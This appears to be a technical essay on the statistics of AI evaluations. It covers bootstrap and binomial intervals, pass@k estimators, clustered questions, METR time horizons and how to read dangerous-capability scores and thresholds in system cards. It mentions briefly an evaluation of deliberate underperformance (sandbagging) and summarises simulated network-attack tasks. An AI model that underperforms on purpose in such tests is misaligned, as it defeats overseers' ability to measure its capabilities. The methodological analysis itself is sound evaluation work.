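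How much extra attempts help depends on the mix of questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works through a test whose success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Compared with one attempt per question, two attempts cut the variance of the score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds. It therefore makes sense to add attempts only until the chance variation divided by n, the number of attempts per question, is small compared with Var(p_i).

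Miller warns against lowering the model's temperature to make repeated attempts agree, as some testers do. On a true/false test with evenly spread success rates, a temperature of zero makes the model give its likelier answer every time. This removes the chance variation between attempts, but every question becomes all-pass or all-fail, so the variance in success rates across questions, Var(p_i), triples from 1/12 to 1/4. Resampling attempts would then give an interval of zero width, even though the score is no more reliable than before. Lowering the temperature can also change the expected score, which rises from 67% to 75% in another of Miller's examples.

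### The intervals in the o3 card

For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI computed 95% intervals for pass@1 with attempt-level resampling, a standard bootstrap that redraws the attempts at each problem. It warns that this method misses some of the variation between problems, and that the intervals are most likely to be too tight when a problem's pass rate is near 0% or 100% and there are few attempts. For example, a model that solves a problem 90% of the time has a 66% chance of succeeding on all of four attempts. If it does, the problem adds nothing to the width of the interval, although the model could easily have failed once.

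OpenAI is only partly right to limit the warning to very small data sets. The formula divides both sources of variance by Q, so adding questions narrows both intervals but doesn't change their ratio. With 2,000 questions in the same mix as the invented test, resampling attempts would give a margin of about half a point either side, and resampling questions would give about two points. The first margin is still a quarter of the second, but with that many questions the gap would rarely change a decision.

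Many dangerous-capability tests are much smaller than that. One of the biology tests in the o3 card has 108 open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols. If the questions are independent, the question-level margin could be as large as nine points either side. OpenAI compares the models' scores on this test with two expert baselines, a median of 42% and a consensus score of 54%, so a nine-point margin would cover most of the 12-point gap between them.

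The card's description covers only pass@1, but the main hacking results are pass@12 from 16 attempts. Attempt-level resampling works badly for that measure. A question with one success in 16 attempts scores 75% on the unbiased estimator, but redrawing its attempts gives scores that average 54%, the same as the biased shortcut, because each redrawn attempt has a 1 in 16 chance of being a success. The whole interval is therefore too low. Question-level resampling avoids the problem by keeping each question's attempts together.

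### Fixed questions or sampled questions

Whether attempt-level resampling is a mistake depends on what the score is meant to describe, and people who run these tests disagree about that.

On one view, the score describes only how the model does on the questions in the test, and the only uncertainty is how the score would change if the tester ran them again. There are good arguments for this view. Specialists write or select test questions rather than drawing them at random, and no list exists of the pool that the questions supposedly come from. A developer who runs the same test on each new version of a model keeps the questions constant by design. And where a threshold comes from experts who answered the same questions, an unusually hard selection lowers the experts' scores as well as the model's, which removes some of its effect on the comparison.

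Researchers who take this view can say so, as Grau García, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) do in *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops*. They made 16 attempts at each problem on several coding tests and state that their intervals cover variation from sampling on fixed tasks, not from the selection of tasks. Grau García and colleagues' model scored 69.3%, plus or minus 1.0 point, on the 164 Python problems that Chen and colleagues wrote to test Codex.

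A reader can estimate the width of the other interval. For a single attempt at a randomly chosen question, the total variance is the score times one minus the score, here 0.21. The published margin, with 164 questions and 16 attempts at each, implies that chance variation between attempts at the same question accounts for about 0.07 of this on average. The remaining 0.14 comes from differences between questions. Putting both numbers into the formula gives a margin of about six points instead of one.

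Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, takes the other view. To measure the skill behind the score, he supposes that the questions were drawn from a much larger "super-population", which he calls hypothetical and unseen. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language version of the argument, identifies the quantity of interest as the average over all possible questions rather than over the ones in the test. Conclusions drawn this way should usually also hold for a new test of the same difficulty.

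*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) follows Miller's framework and studies a stricter form of pass@k, in which a correct answer counts only if a second model approves the reasoning. On mathematics tests with 64 attempts per question, the stricter score was on average 19.7 points lower than ordinary pass@64 for an older generation of models (interval 16.4 to 23.0) and 4.1 points lower for a newer one (2.7 to 5.5). The intervals come from resampling the questions, which is appropriate because the paper's claim is about a generation of models rather than particular olympiad problems.

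Miller's view is the better one for decisions about capability levels, because those decisions concern tasks outside the test. The questions are not a random sample, and of the two methods, only question-level resampling makes any allowance for how they were selected. It still can't correct a biased selection, such as one that favours tasks a program can mark automatically.

Testers can also keep part of the design fixed when they resample. In OpenAI's test of GPT-6 Astra on 22 runtimes, parsers and proxies, redrawing all 22 regardless of kind gives an interval of about 25% to 66% around the score of 45.5%. If OpenAI chose the proportion of each kind deliberately, testers can redraw within each kind instead, which gives about 26% to 65%. The interval narrows only slightly because most of the variation is within the kinds.

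### Questions that belong together

Resampling individual questions relies on the questions being independent, and they often aren't. Suppose a tester writes three questions from each of ten laboratory protocols. A model that knows a protocol will tend to get all three questions right, and one that doesn't will tend to miss all three. In the extreme case, where the model always gets all three right or all three wrong, the 30 questions carry only as much information as ten. At a score of 50%, resampling individual questions would then give a margin of about 18 points either side, when the correct margin is about 31.

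The remedy is to resample whole groups of questions. The tester draws ten protocols with replacement from the original ten, and includes all three questions and all their attempts each time a protocol is drawn. This widens the interval, but by less when the questions in a group are only partly alike. If every group has m questions and the scores of questions in the same group have a correlation of r, the width grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)r), which is about 1.4 for three questions per protocol and a correlation of 0.5.

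Miller measured the effect with Anthropic's models on ordinary benchmarks. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, grouping the questions by passage tripled the standard error, which is the estimated standard deviation of the score. This makes the test about as informative as 1,000 unrelated questions. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the standard error nearly doubled. On RACE-H, a reading test with about three questions per passage, it grew by only 10%. The size of the effect is hard to guess beforehand, so the tester has to compute it.

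Translations cause a similar difficulty in the study by Taşaltı and colleagues. Three of the four tests behind their averages are the same 30 competition problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese. They write that they redrew questions within each combination of model and test. If they did this separately for each language, they treated the three versions of a problem as unrelated questions, which probably makes the intervals somewhat too narrow. The contrast between 19.7 and 4.1 points is large enough to remain after correcting for this.

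Readers of dangerous-capability test results often can't make the correction themselves. In the o3 system card, for example, OpenAI gives the number of questions in the protocol test but not the number of protocols the questions were drawn from.

### How often the intervals contain the true value

Simulation can check coverage, because the person running it knows the true answer. In a 2026 post on its engineering blog, the job-search company Indeed simulated a model that sorts items into four categories and is right 70% of the time. It generated 2,000 data sets for each setting, computed intervals by several methods from 5,000 redraws each, and counted how many contained 70%. With 200 questions and five attempts at each, the results were:

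| Method | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw questions with all their attempts | 95.2% | 5.9 points |
| Redraw questions, then attempts | 98.9% | 7.8 points |
| Redraw questions, keep one random attempt from each | 100% | 12.7 points |
| Take the majority answer to each question, then redraw questions | 0% | 8.9 points |

Resampling only the questions gave intervals of the right width. Redrawing the attempts as well made them about 31% wider than necessary, almost exactly the increase expected from counting the chance variation twice. Both results held with 100 and 400 questions.

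An interval has to estimate the same quantity as the score it accompanies. The majority-answer method failed because it estimates the accuracy of the majority answer rather than that of a single attempt. If a model picks the right one of two answers 70% of the time, the majority of three attempts is right 78% of the time. The intervals settled around the majority answer's accuracy, and none contained the single-attempt accuracy of 70%.

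Indeed did not simulate attempt-level resampling, but the variance formula gives a good estimate of how it would perform. In Indeed's setting, its intervals would contain the pool average about 90% of the time. Coverage is this high because the simulated questions hardly differ in difficulty, with only 2.5% of the variance of a single attempt coming from differences between questions. In the invented 20-question test, that share is 80%, and the intervals would contain the pool average only about a third of the time.

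The same percentage limits how much extra attempts can narrow the interval. Indeed shows that the interval's width can never fall below its single-attempt width multiplied by the square root of that percentage. The limit is 16% of the single-attempt width in the simulation and 89% in the 20-question test. On real multiple-choice questions in mathematics and biology, Indeed's estimates of the percentage ranged from about 0% to 90%, so it suggests starting with three to five attempts and using a pilot run to check whether more are worth running.

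The smallest simulated test had 100 questions, which is more than many hacking tests have. Earlier work by Field and Welsh (2007) used far fewer groups and found that this kind of resampling consistently underestimated the variance. Standard small-sample theory also puts the coverage of a nominal 95% interval below 95%, at roughly 93% for 20 questions and 90% for either ten questions or ten protocols with three questions each.

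For an ordinary average, the tester can skip the bootstrap. Miller recommends dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by √Q to get the standard error, then extending the interval 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. In the 20-question test this gives 30% to 70% again. In Indeed's simulation the two methods were equally good, with coverage of 94.7% for the formula and 95.2% for the bootstrap. The formula gives too narrow an interval, 39% to 61%, if the tester treats all 80 attempts as separate questions. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the measure is complicated. Indeed replies that complicated cases are common, and prefers one method that works for all of them.

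### METR's three-level bootstrap

METR's time horizons are a complicated case of this kind. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) made about eight attempts at each of 170 tasks, fitted a curve of success rate against task length, and found the length at which the curve crosses 50%. No simple formula gives the standard error of this estimate, so they bootstrapped it with 10,000 redraws, each time resampling families of similar tasks, then tasks within each family, then attempts within each task.

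METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes the same three levels for a larger suite of about 230 tasks in about 80 families, each with one to 20 tasks. METR weights each task in proportion to one over the square root of its family's size, so that large families don't dominate, and it recomputes these weights and refits the curve for every redraw. Given Indeed's result for two levels, METR's intervals are probably too wide, because redrawing tasks and attempts within families double-counts variation already present between the families.

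The intervals are still very wide, mainly because of task selection, which METR estimates often moves a horizon by a factor of two in either direction. Adding tasks can narrow them. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 changed little, from 289 minutes to 320, but its interval shrank from 110–1,268 minutes to 170–729.

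The revision was also a rough test of the old intervals. METR lists old and new estimates for seven models, and six of the new estimates fall inside the model's old interval. The exception is a version of GPT-4, which dropped from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, below the old interval's lower bound of 4.0. Most of the tasks were in both suites, so the estimates should have agreed more closely than estimates from two unrelated suites would. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. A bootstrap interval doesn't account for such a change, because the bootstrap resamples only the old tasks.

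These intervals are too wide for some comparisons. When METR moved its tests to different software, it ran the same tasks on both systems. The horizon for o3 was 94 minutes on the old system (interval 49 to 171) and 78 minutes on the new one (interval 39 to 150). Although these intervals overlap, a task-by-task comparison found that o3 scored significantly higher on the old system. The tasks were identical, so their selection couldn't explain a gap, and it is right to treat the questions as fixed for this purpose. METR acknowledges that its intervals overstate the variation between runs.

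Comparisons between models benefit similarly, because an easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon and the errors are largely shared. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the trend than in any one model's horizon. They estimated that horizons doubled every 207 days, with an interval of 166 to 240 days, which is much narrower in relative terms than the interval for a single model.

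The published bootstrap intervals don't include uncertainty about task lengths or the choice of curve. Task lengths are estimates, and people had completed only five of the 31 longest tasks in the enlarged suite under timed conditions. METR calculates that correcting for errors in task length might lower the horizons of leading models by about 30%, but it can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers the horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

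A few tasks can change an estimate substantially near the top of the range. When METR left out the 15% of tasks that are public, the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to just over seven. Nearly all of the drop came from a few research-engineering tasks on which the model did unusually well. The suite has no task longer than 30 hours, and METR marks measurements above 16 hours as unreliable in its running tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

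A redraw can only contain tasks that are already in the suite. If a model solves all of them or none of them, every redraw gives the same score, so all three versions of the bootstrap produce an interval of zero width. The tester then needs an exact or Bayesian interval instead.

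## Small tests, zero successes and comparison with a threshold

On small tests, the usual methods produce intervals that look reasonable but are too narrow, as well as zero-width intervals, which are easier to notice. This matters for dangerous-capability testing, where a test may have a few dozen questions or consist of one long task that the tester repeats.

### Why the usual intervals fail

The normal approximation, the standard-error method that Miller recommends, estimates the spread of a score from the score itself. With one attempt at each of Q questions and a score of s, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/Q), which shrinks as the score approaches 0% or 100%. So if a good model has a lucky run, its score is too high and its interval is too narrow.

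Suppose a model's true success rate is 90% and the test has ten questions. The model has a 35% chance of answering all ten correctly, in which case the tester would report 100% with a margin of error of zero. If it answers nine correctly, the interval runs from 71% to 109%. A bootstrap interval can't go above 100%, but it also has zero width when every answer is correct.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured how much this matters in *Don't use the CLT in LLM evals*. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation for large samples.) They drew 100 true success rates evenly from 0 to 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 tests in all. They measured the coverage of several kinds of interval. The normal and bootstrap intervals fell well short of their nominal coverage on the small tests.

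Bowyer and colleagues plot the coverage, but their setup is simple enough to calculate it directly for the normal approximation. A nominal 95% interval would contain the true rate about 50% of the time with 3 questions, 77% with 10, 87% with 30 and 92% with 100. Much of the shortfall comes from tests on which the model gets everything right or everything wrong, which happens on 18% of ten-question tests if success rates are evenly spread.

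Intervals from small tests are even less reliable when the questions are grouped. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests made of groups of five related questions. On small tests, the normal interval contained the true value less often than it should, even after they corrected it for the grouping. Only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups had the right coverage at every test size, from 2 groups to 60.

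The main simulations somewhat favour the Bayesian methods because they generated data the way those methods assume, with every success rate equally likely. Bowyer and colleagues also tried success rates clustered around 17%, 50% and 83%. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide on the smallest tests, which is less dangerous than being too narrow, and the problem shrank quickly as they added questions.

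Bowyer and colleagues object to using the normal approximation with fewer than a few hundred questions. They agree that it works with thousands, so their objection is consistent with Miller's advice to use the standard error on large benchmarks.

### Choosing a better interval

Here x is the number of successes among M independent results, which can be single attempts at M questions or M attempts at one question.

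The Wilson interval contains every true rate for which the observed score would be within 1.96 standard deviations, with the standard deviation calculated from the true rate instead of the observed one. With z = 1.96, its ends are

[x + z²/2 ± z · √(x(M − x)/M + z²/4)] / (M + z²)

The middle of this interval is close to the score the model would have with two extra successes and two extra failures. That keeps the interval within 0–100% and stops it from shrinking to a single value.

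The Clopper-Pearson interval, often called exact, is calculated directly from binomial probabilities. If a test produces x successes, the upper end of the 95% interval is the success rate at which x or fewer successes would occur 2.5% of the time, and the lower end is the rate at which x or more would occur 2.5% of the time. The interval's coverage is at least 95% whatever the true rate, and usually higher.

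The simplest Bayesian interval assumes, as Hariri and colleagues' method does, that all success rates are equally likely before the test. After x successes in M attempts, the rate has a beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and M − x + 1, and the interval runs from the 2.5% point of that distribution to its 97.5% point.

| Method | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 30–90% | 71–109% | 0–0% |
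| Wilson | 31–83% | 60–98% | 0–28% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 26–88% | 55–100% | 0–31% |
| Bayesian | 31–83% | 59–98% | 0–28% |

All of these formulas assume independent results, so they don't apply when several attempts at each of several questions are pooled. In the Astra card, OpenAI gives Wilson intervals for a test of deliberate underperformance with three attempts at each of 400 questions. If OpenAI counted each attempt as a separate result, the intervals could be too narrow by a factor of up to 1.7.

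A beta-binomial model handles data of this kind. It has an overall success rate θ and a number d that measures how similar the groups are. Each group of questions gets its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters dθ and d(1 − θ), and the number of correct answers in the group is binomial with that rate. The groups have nearly the same success rate when d is large, but when d is small the AI model tends to get a whole group right or a whole group wrong.

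To compute the interval, Bowyer and colleagues draw 10,000 pairs of θ and d at random, weight each pair by how well it predicts the observed results, and resample the pairs using those weights. The interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the resampled θ values.

The same model works for repeated attempts if we treat each question as a group and its attempts as members. On the invented 20-question test from the previous section, it gives an interval of roughly 30% to 70%, about the same as the interval from redrawing the questions. With very few groups, the result depends heavily on the starting assumption about d, so a tester should try more than one assumption.

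Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals over Clopper-Pearson intervals, which they consider too wide. That is good advice for describing a score, but a Wilson limit can be too low to support a claim of safety. Suppose a model fails all 30 attempts at a task, and the developer wants an upper limit on its true success rate with only a 5% risk that the limit is too low. The one-sided Wilson limit is 8.3%, but a model with that success rate would fail all 30 attempts 7.5% of the time, which is more than the 5% allowed. The one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit is 9.5%, and a model with that success rate would fail all 30 attempts 5% of the time.

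| Situation | Suitable interval |
|---|---|
| Independent results, some successes and some failures | Wilson or Bayesian |
| No successes, no failures, or a claim that a rate is below some limit | Clopper-Pearson |
| Several attempts per question, or questions in groups | Beta-binomial |
| At least several hundred independent questions or groups | Standard error or question-level bootstrap |

### No successes in 30 trials

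The larger of the two simulated networks in OpenAI's o3 card imitates a small online retailer. The model starts with access to one Linux machine. It has to find an administrator's password on an unprotected server, use it to get into the online shop, run its own code there, and steal sensitive data from cloud storage. Given only the goal and a login key, o3 failed all 30 trials, so its pass@12, OpenAI's main measure, is 0%.

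The upper limit is much higher. If each trial succeeds with probability p, all 30 fail with probability (1 − p)^30. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or 9.5%. A model with a 9.5% chance per attempt would have a pass@12 of 1 − (1 − 0.095)^12, which is about 70%. In general, after n attempts without a success, the one-sided 95% upper limit on pass@k is

1 − 0.05^(k/n)

For the easier network, where OpenAI ran 16 trials, the upper limit on the success rate is 17% per attempt and 89% for pass@12. So the trials alone can't rule out that an attacker with twelve attempts would usually succeed.

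A developer needs 52 trials without a success to get the limit on pass@12 below 50%, 162 to get it below 20%, and 342 to get it below 10%.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, have the same chance of success, and share no setup fault such as the ten-command limit in the login-page example. OpenAI's other trials partly address the last assumption. When OpenAI gave o3 part of the solution code, the model solved both networks with fairly high accuracy, so the networks were solvable and the tools worked.

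Pooling trials from different versions of a model lowers the limit, but it is valid only if every version has the same chance of success. OpenAI tested o3 on the retailer network with and without web browsing, and with and without its training to refuse. If that makes four versions with 30 trials each, the limit from 120 failures is 2.5% per attempt and 26% for pass@12. However, an attacker would use the most capable version, and only 30 of the failures come from that one.

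o3's partial progress is better evidence of its weakness than its zero successes. OpenAI tracked milestones and found that, without help, its models did not get very far into the retailer's network. With hints, they got stuck when they had to run their own code on the retailer's server. A model that fails early in a long chain of steps probably has a success rate far below 9.5%, though OpenAI cautions that the milestones are only a rough measure.

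The milestone results are less reassuring for the easier network, where o4-mini reached every milestone unaided and failed only at the final exploit. It scored zero, as would a model that made no progress, but it came closer to succeeding.

Like a score of zero, a perfect score on a small test needs a confidence limit, in this case a lower one. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a set of hacking tasks that includes six expected to take an expert eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, solved all six on every attempt. If those six are a sample of similar tasks, the one-sided 95% lower limit on the share it can solve is 0.05^(1/6), or 61%. AISI measures the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, and the model would have to solve 14 out of 14 long tasks to put the lower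 limit above 80%. AISI warns that its longer estimates rest on only these six tasks.

### Three in ten against six in ten

It is hard to compare two models on a few attempts. AISI also runs The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of the same model completed it in 6 of 10.

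The success rate doubled, but the Clopper-Pearson intervals are 7–65% for the earlier version and 26–88% for the newer one. As with METR's two systems, the overlap doesn't show whether the underlying rates differ, so the tester should examine the difference directly.

Fisher's exact test does this by starting from the total of nine successes in 20 attempts. If the two versions were equally capable, every way of distributing those nine successes among the 20 attempts would be equally likely. A split at least as uneven as three and six, in either direction, would occur 37% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, the result is no evidence of a difference.

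A Bayesian comparison gives a 90% probability that the newer version has the higher success rate, assuming all rates are equally likely beforehand. The p-value from Fisher's test measures something different, and Bowyer and colleagues also point out that the test is conservative on small samples. For a safety decision, a 90% probability is enough to justify treating the newer version as more dangerous, but not to say how much more, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 12 points in favour of the earlier version to 60 in favour of the newer one.

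AISI had other evidence when it called the newer version's results stronger. In 3 of 10 attempts, the newer version also completed a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which the earlier version had never completed.

Equal counts are just as uninformative. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that some sceptics point to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which performs on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. On The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 and the earlier Mythos version each succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, but their true success rates could still differ by up to about 36 percentage points in either direction.

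A tester would need 40 to 50 attempts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%. That is expensive when each attempt may use up to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses only five attempts for this range. A model that failed all five could still have a success rate of 45%.

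Counting steps gives more information per attempt. In April, Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. AISI draws a shaded band around each average from the worst run to the best, and readers may mistake it for a confidence interval. The chance of another run falling outside the band is as high as 18% with ten runs and 33% with five. The band also tends to widen with more runs, whereas a confidence interval narrows.

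### Comparing models on the same questions

When two models take a test with many questions, the tester can compare their scores question by question, as METR did with its two systems. Subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question removes the effect of difficulty common to both. The standard error of the average difference is the standard deviation of those differences divided by √Q, where Q is the number of questions.

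In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, model A answers 50 correctly and model B answers 60. Treating the scores as independent gives a difference of 10 points, with an interval from −4 to 24. But the models may have answered many of the same questions correctly. If both are right on the same 45 questions and wrong on the same 35, then only A is right on 5 and only B is right on 15. A question-by-question comparison takes this overlap into account and narrows the interval to about 1 to 19 points, which excludes zero.

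The gain depends on how strongly the two models' question scores are correlated. Anthropic found correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for leading models on popular benchmarks and describes the method as a free reduction in variance. If both models' scores vary equally, a correlation of r multiplies the standard error by √(1 − r), so the interval is 16% narrower at r = 0.3 and 45% narrower at r = 0.7.

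This doesn't help with The Last Ones, because that comparison involves a single task, with no differences in difficulty to remove.

On small tests, the paired standard error has the same weaknesses as the ordinary one. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals based on it contained the true difference much less often than they should, and recommend a Bayesian version. A simpler check uses only the questions on which the models disagree. If the models were equally good, each of those questions would be equally likely to favour either one, and in the invented test a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would happen 4% of the time. If all the disagreements favour the same model, at least six are needed to meet the 5% standard.

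Before running a test, the same reasoning gives the number of questions needed. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ at the 5% level, the standard formula is

Q ≈ 7.85 · 2v(1 − r) / δ²

where v is the variance of one model's question scores. With one attempt per question and scores near 50%, v is 0.25, and the formula gives these approximate numbers:

| True difference | Unpaired | Paired, r = 0.3 | Paired, r = 0.7 |
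|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 4,360 | 3,050 | 1,310 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 1,100 | 470 |
| 10 points | 390 | 275 | 120 |
| 20 points | 100 | 70 | 30 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many questions. A test with about 100 questions can reliably detect a difference of 10 to 20 points between two models, but showing that a new model is 3 points better or worse requires a test many times larger. Anthropic suggests that researchers may sometimes calculate the number of questions needed and conclude that a test is not worth running on a particular pair of models.

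### Comparing a score with a threshold

GPT-6 Astra stayed below the threshold on only one High-level biology test, the set of 108 protocol questions that OpenAI had also used for o3. The threshold was 54%, and Astra scored 41.36%, or 45.37% when OpenAI counted refusals as successes.

The higher score equals 49 correct answers out of 108. OpenAI doesn't give an interval, but one can be estimated by treating the questions as an independent sample. The interval is widest if Astra always solves or always fails each question, because extra attempts then add no information. In that case it is about 36% to 55%, which just includes the threshold. If Astra's results varied from attempt to attempt, the interval would be narrower. With three attempts per question, a number that would fit both published scores, it could be as narrow as 40% to 51%. If several questions came from the same protocol, the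 interval could be wider than any of these.

A developer claiming that a model has reached a threshold should show that the lower end of the interval is above it, and one claiming that the model has not reached it should show that the upper end is below it. The score alone is unreliable in close cases, because a model whose true rate is exactly at the threshold will score below it about half the time.

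Safety decisions should usually be based on the upper end of the interval. A developer that wrongly concludes a capability is absent may release the model without the necessary safeguards. Wrongly concluding that it is present costs money and inconveniences users, but the developer can correct that mistake later with a better test.

A claim in one direction needs only a one-sided limit. For Astra, the one-sided 95% upper limit is between 53% and 54%, just under the threshold, whereas the upper end of the two-sided interval was just over it. A developer should therefore decide which to use before seeing the result. One more correct answer than Astra's 49 would have pushed the one-sided limit over 54%. The choice of limit did not affect Astra's classification, because OpenAI treated it as High based on the other tests.

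This rule makes it very hard to clear a model with a small test, which gives developers a reason to build larger ones. With a threshold of 54%, a model would have to score 30% or less on a 20-question test. With 108 questions the maximum is 45%, and with 1,000 it is about 51%. A developer who compares only the score with the threshold has no such incentive, since a small test is as likely as a large one to put a borderline model below the threshold.

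The 54% threshold is also uncertain. It comes from 19 scientists with doctorates and at least a year of laboratory experience. In the Astra card, OpenAI calls it the 80th percentile of expert performance, meaning that four fifths of such experts would score lower. In the earlier o3 card, OpenAI called it the consensus baseline. These are different quantities, and OpenAI doesn't explain the change in either card.

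If the Astra card's description is correct, 19 people are too few to estimate an 80th percentile precisely. A 95% interval for it runs from the twelfth-lowest score in the group to the highest. The twelfth-lowest score must be between 42%, the experts' median in the o3 card, and 54%, so the true 80th percentile could be below Astra's 45%. The threshold for another of the High-level tests is based on only 12 experts, and there is a 7% chance that all 12 scored below the true 80th percentile.

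A developer can avoid this by treating 54% as a fixed threshold that it has chosen, so only the model's score is uncertain. That is reasonable for running a policy, but the developer then can't say with confidence that a model below the threshold performs worse than a strong expert. To support that claim, it would have to compare the model with the experts question by question, as it would compare two models, and include the variation between experts in the interval.

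## What cannot be known when the number of attempts is not stated

System cards nearly always give the number of questions in a test, but they often leave out the number of attempts at each one. Without that number, a reader can't put a correct interval around the score. They also may not know which score it is, because "solved" can mean that the model succeeded on its only attempt or at least once in many attempts.

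### Ten targets out of 22

OpenAI's Sandbox Bench tests whether a model can successfully attack 22 runtimes, parsers and proxies. The model gets the source code of each program and an isolated copy to attack, and succeeds if it recovers a protected string. OpenAI reports that Astra succeeded on 10 of the 22 targets (45.5%) and GPT-5.6 Sol on one (4.5%), but the text of the card doesn't state how many attempts either model had.

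If each model had one attempt per target, the scores are pass@1, and the Wilson intervals are 27–65% for Astra and 1–22% for Sol. But OpenAI may have made five attempts and counted a target as solved if any of them worked. Astra's ten targets could then represent as few as ten successes in 110 attempts, a pass@1 of 9.1%. Taking the published score as exact, the two readings imply:

| What OpenAI may have done | Astra's pass@1 | Astra's pass@5 |
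|---|---|---|
| One attempt per target | 45.5% | 45.5–95% |
| Five attempts, any success counts | 9.1–45.5% | 45.5% |

The success rate could therefore be 9% or 45% for an attacker who gets only one try, and 45% or 95% for one who can make five tries in private.

The comparison between the two models is more secure. Sol's one success was on a runtime. If Astra also broke into that runtime, the models differ on nine targets, all in Astra's favour, and two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven only 0.4% of the time. If Astra failed on it, the split is ten to one, and the probability is 1.2%. Both figures are valid only if the models had the same number of attempts. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt on every target would be expected to solve nine of the 22 within five attempts, but only about two with a single attempt. Nothing in the card suggests that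 OpenAI gave the models different numbers of attempts, but a reader can't rule it out.

More questions would reduce the noise but would not show how many attempts the model had at each one. Irregular tested Astra on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, and Astra solved 86 of them (38%). With one attempt at each, and treating the challenges as independent, the interval is 32–45%. If "solved" meant at least once in five attempts, pass@1 could be as low as 7.6%.

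Publishing a second number can settle what "solved" means. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports Irregular's results on its long attack scenarios as 5 of 11 solved, with an average success rate of 11%, so "solved" must mean solved at least once. If every scenario had the same number of attempts, the two figures also imply that Irregular made at least four attempts per scenario. Five solved scenarios require at least five successes, and with three attempts per scenario the success rate would be at least 5 in 33, or 15%.

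### When more trials change the result

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a case where the number of trials changed the result. ChatGPT agent, an earlier OpenAI system, had failed all 16 trials on a simulated network where it had to gain extra permissions. When OpenAI ran the test again with 30 trials, the system succeeded once, which raised its pass@12 on that network from 0% to 40%.

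OpenAI attributes the higher score to the larger number of trials, which is only partly right because the unbiased estimator doesn't rise on average as trials increase. The extra trials gave a rare success more chances to appear, and one appeared. A system that succeeds once in 30 trials on average would fail 16 in a row 58% of the time, so the two results are consistent. If neither card stated n, a reader who saw 0% in one and 40% in the next would probably conclude that the system or the test had changed.

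On the same network, the small model gpt-5-thinking-mini succeeded in 2 of 30 trials, for a pass@12 of 65%, and the larger gpt-5-thinking never succeeded. OpenAI describes the small model as performing much better on these networks. The unaided trials barely support that, because if two equally capable models had two successes between them, one of them would have both about half the time. The trials with hints are better evidence, because in them gpt-5-thinking-mini solved this network consistently and became the first model to solve the online retailer.

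By March 2026 OpenAI had expanded the set to 15 networks and simplified the measure so that a model passed a network if it succeeded at least once in 16 trials. GPT-5.4 passed 11 networks (73%) and GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 (80%). OpenAI calls GPT-5.4's result a step down, but because it states the rule and the number of trials, a reader can see how weak the evidence for that is. GPT-5.4's average success rate per trial could be anywhere from 4.6% to 73%. The scores differ by only one network, and a model with a 10% chance of success per trial would fail all 16 trials on a network 19% of the time.

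### Small differences and missing error bars

Cards often compare models that are only a few points apart. When two models answer the same questions, chance variation in their attempts gives the difference a 95% margin of at most

1.96 · √(0.5 / (nQ))

The margin reaches this maximum if both models have a 50% chance of answering each question correctly. For OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench, which has 156 questions about faulty laboratory procedures, the maximum is 11 points with one attempt per question, 5 points with five and 3.5 points with ten.

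OpenAI calls gpt-5-thinking the strongest model on this test because it scored one percentage point more than o3. That is about one and a half questions, too small a difference to be reliable with any realistic number of attempts. In the card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that Sol scored three points lower than the older GPT-5.5 on the same test, and suggests that the difference could be noise. This is plausible if the models attempted each question once, but much less so if they attempted each one fifty times. The card's description of the test doesn't include the number of attempts.

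A reader also needs the number of attempts, n, to interpret a published interval. The o3 and GPT-5 cards compute intervals by resampling attempts, which makes them too narrow when n is small. Multiplying the width by √(n/(n − 1)) corrects this. The correction widens the interval by 41% for two attempts, 22% for three, 15% for four and 5% for ten.

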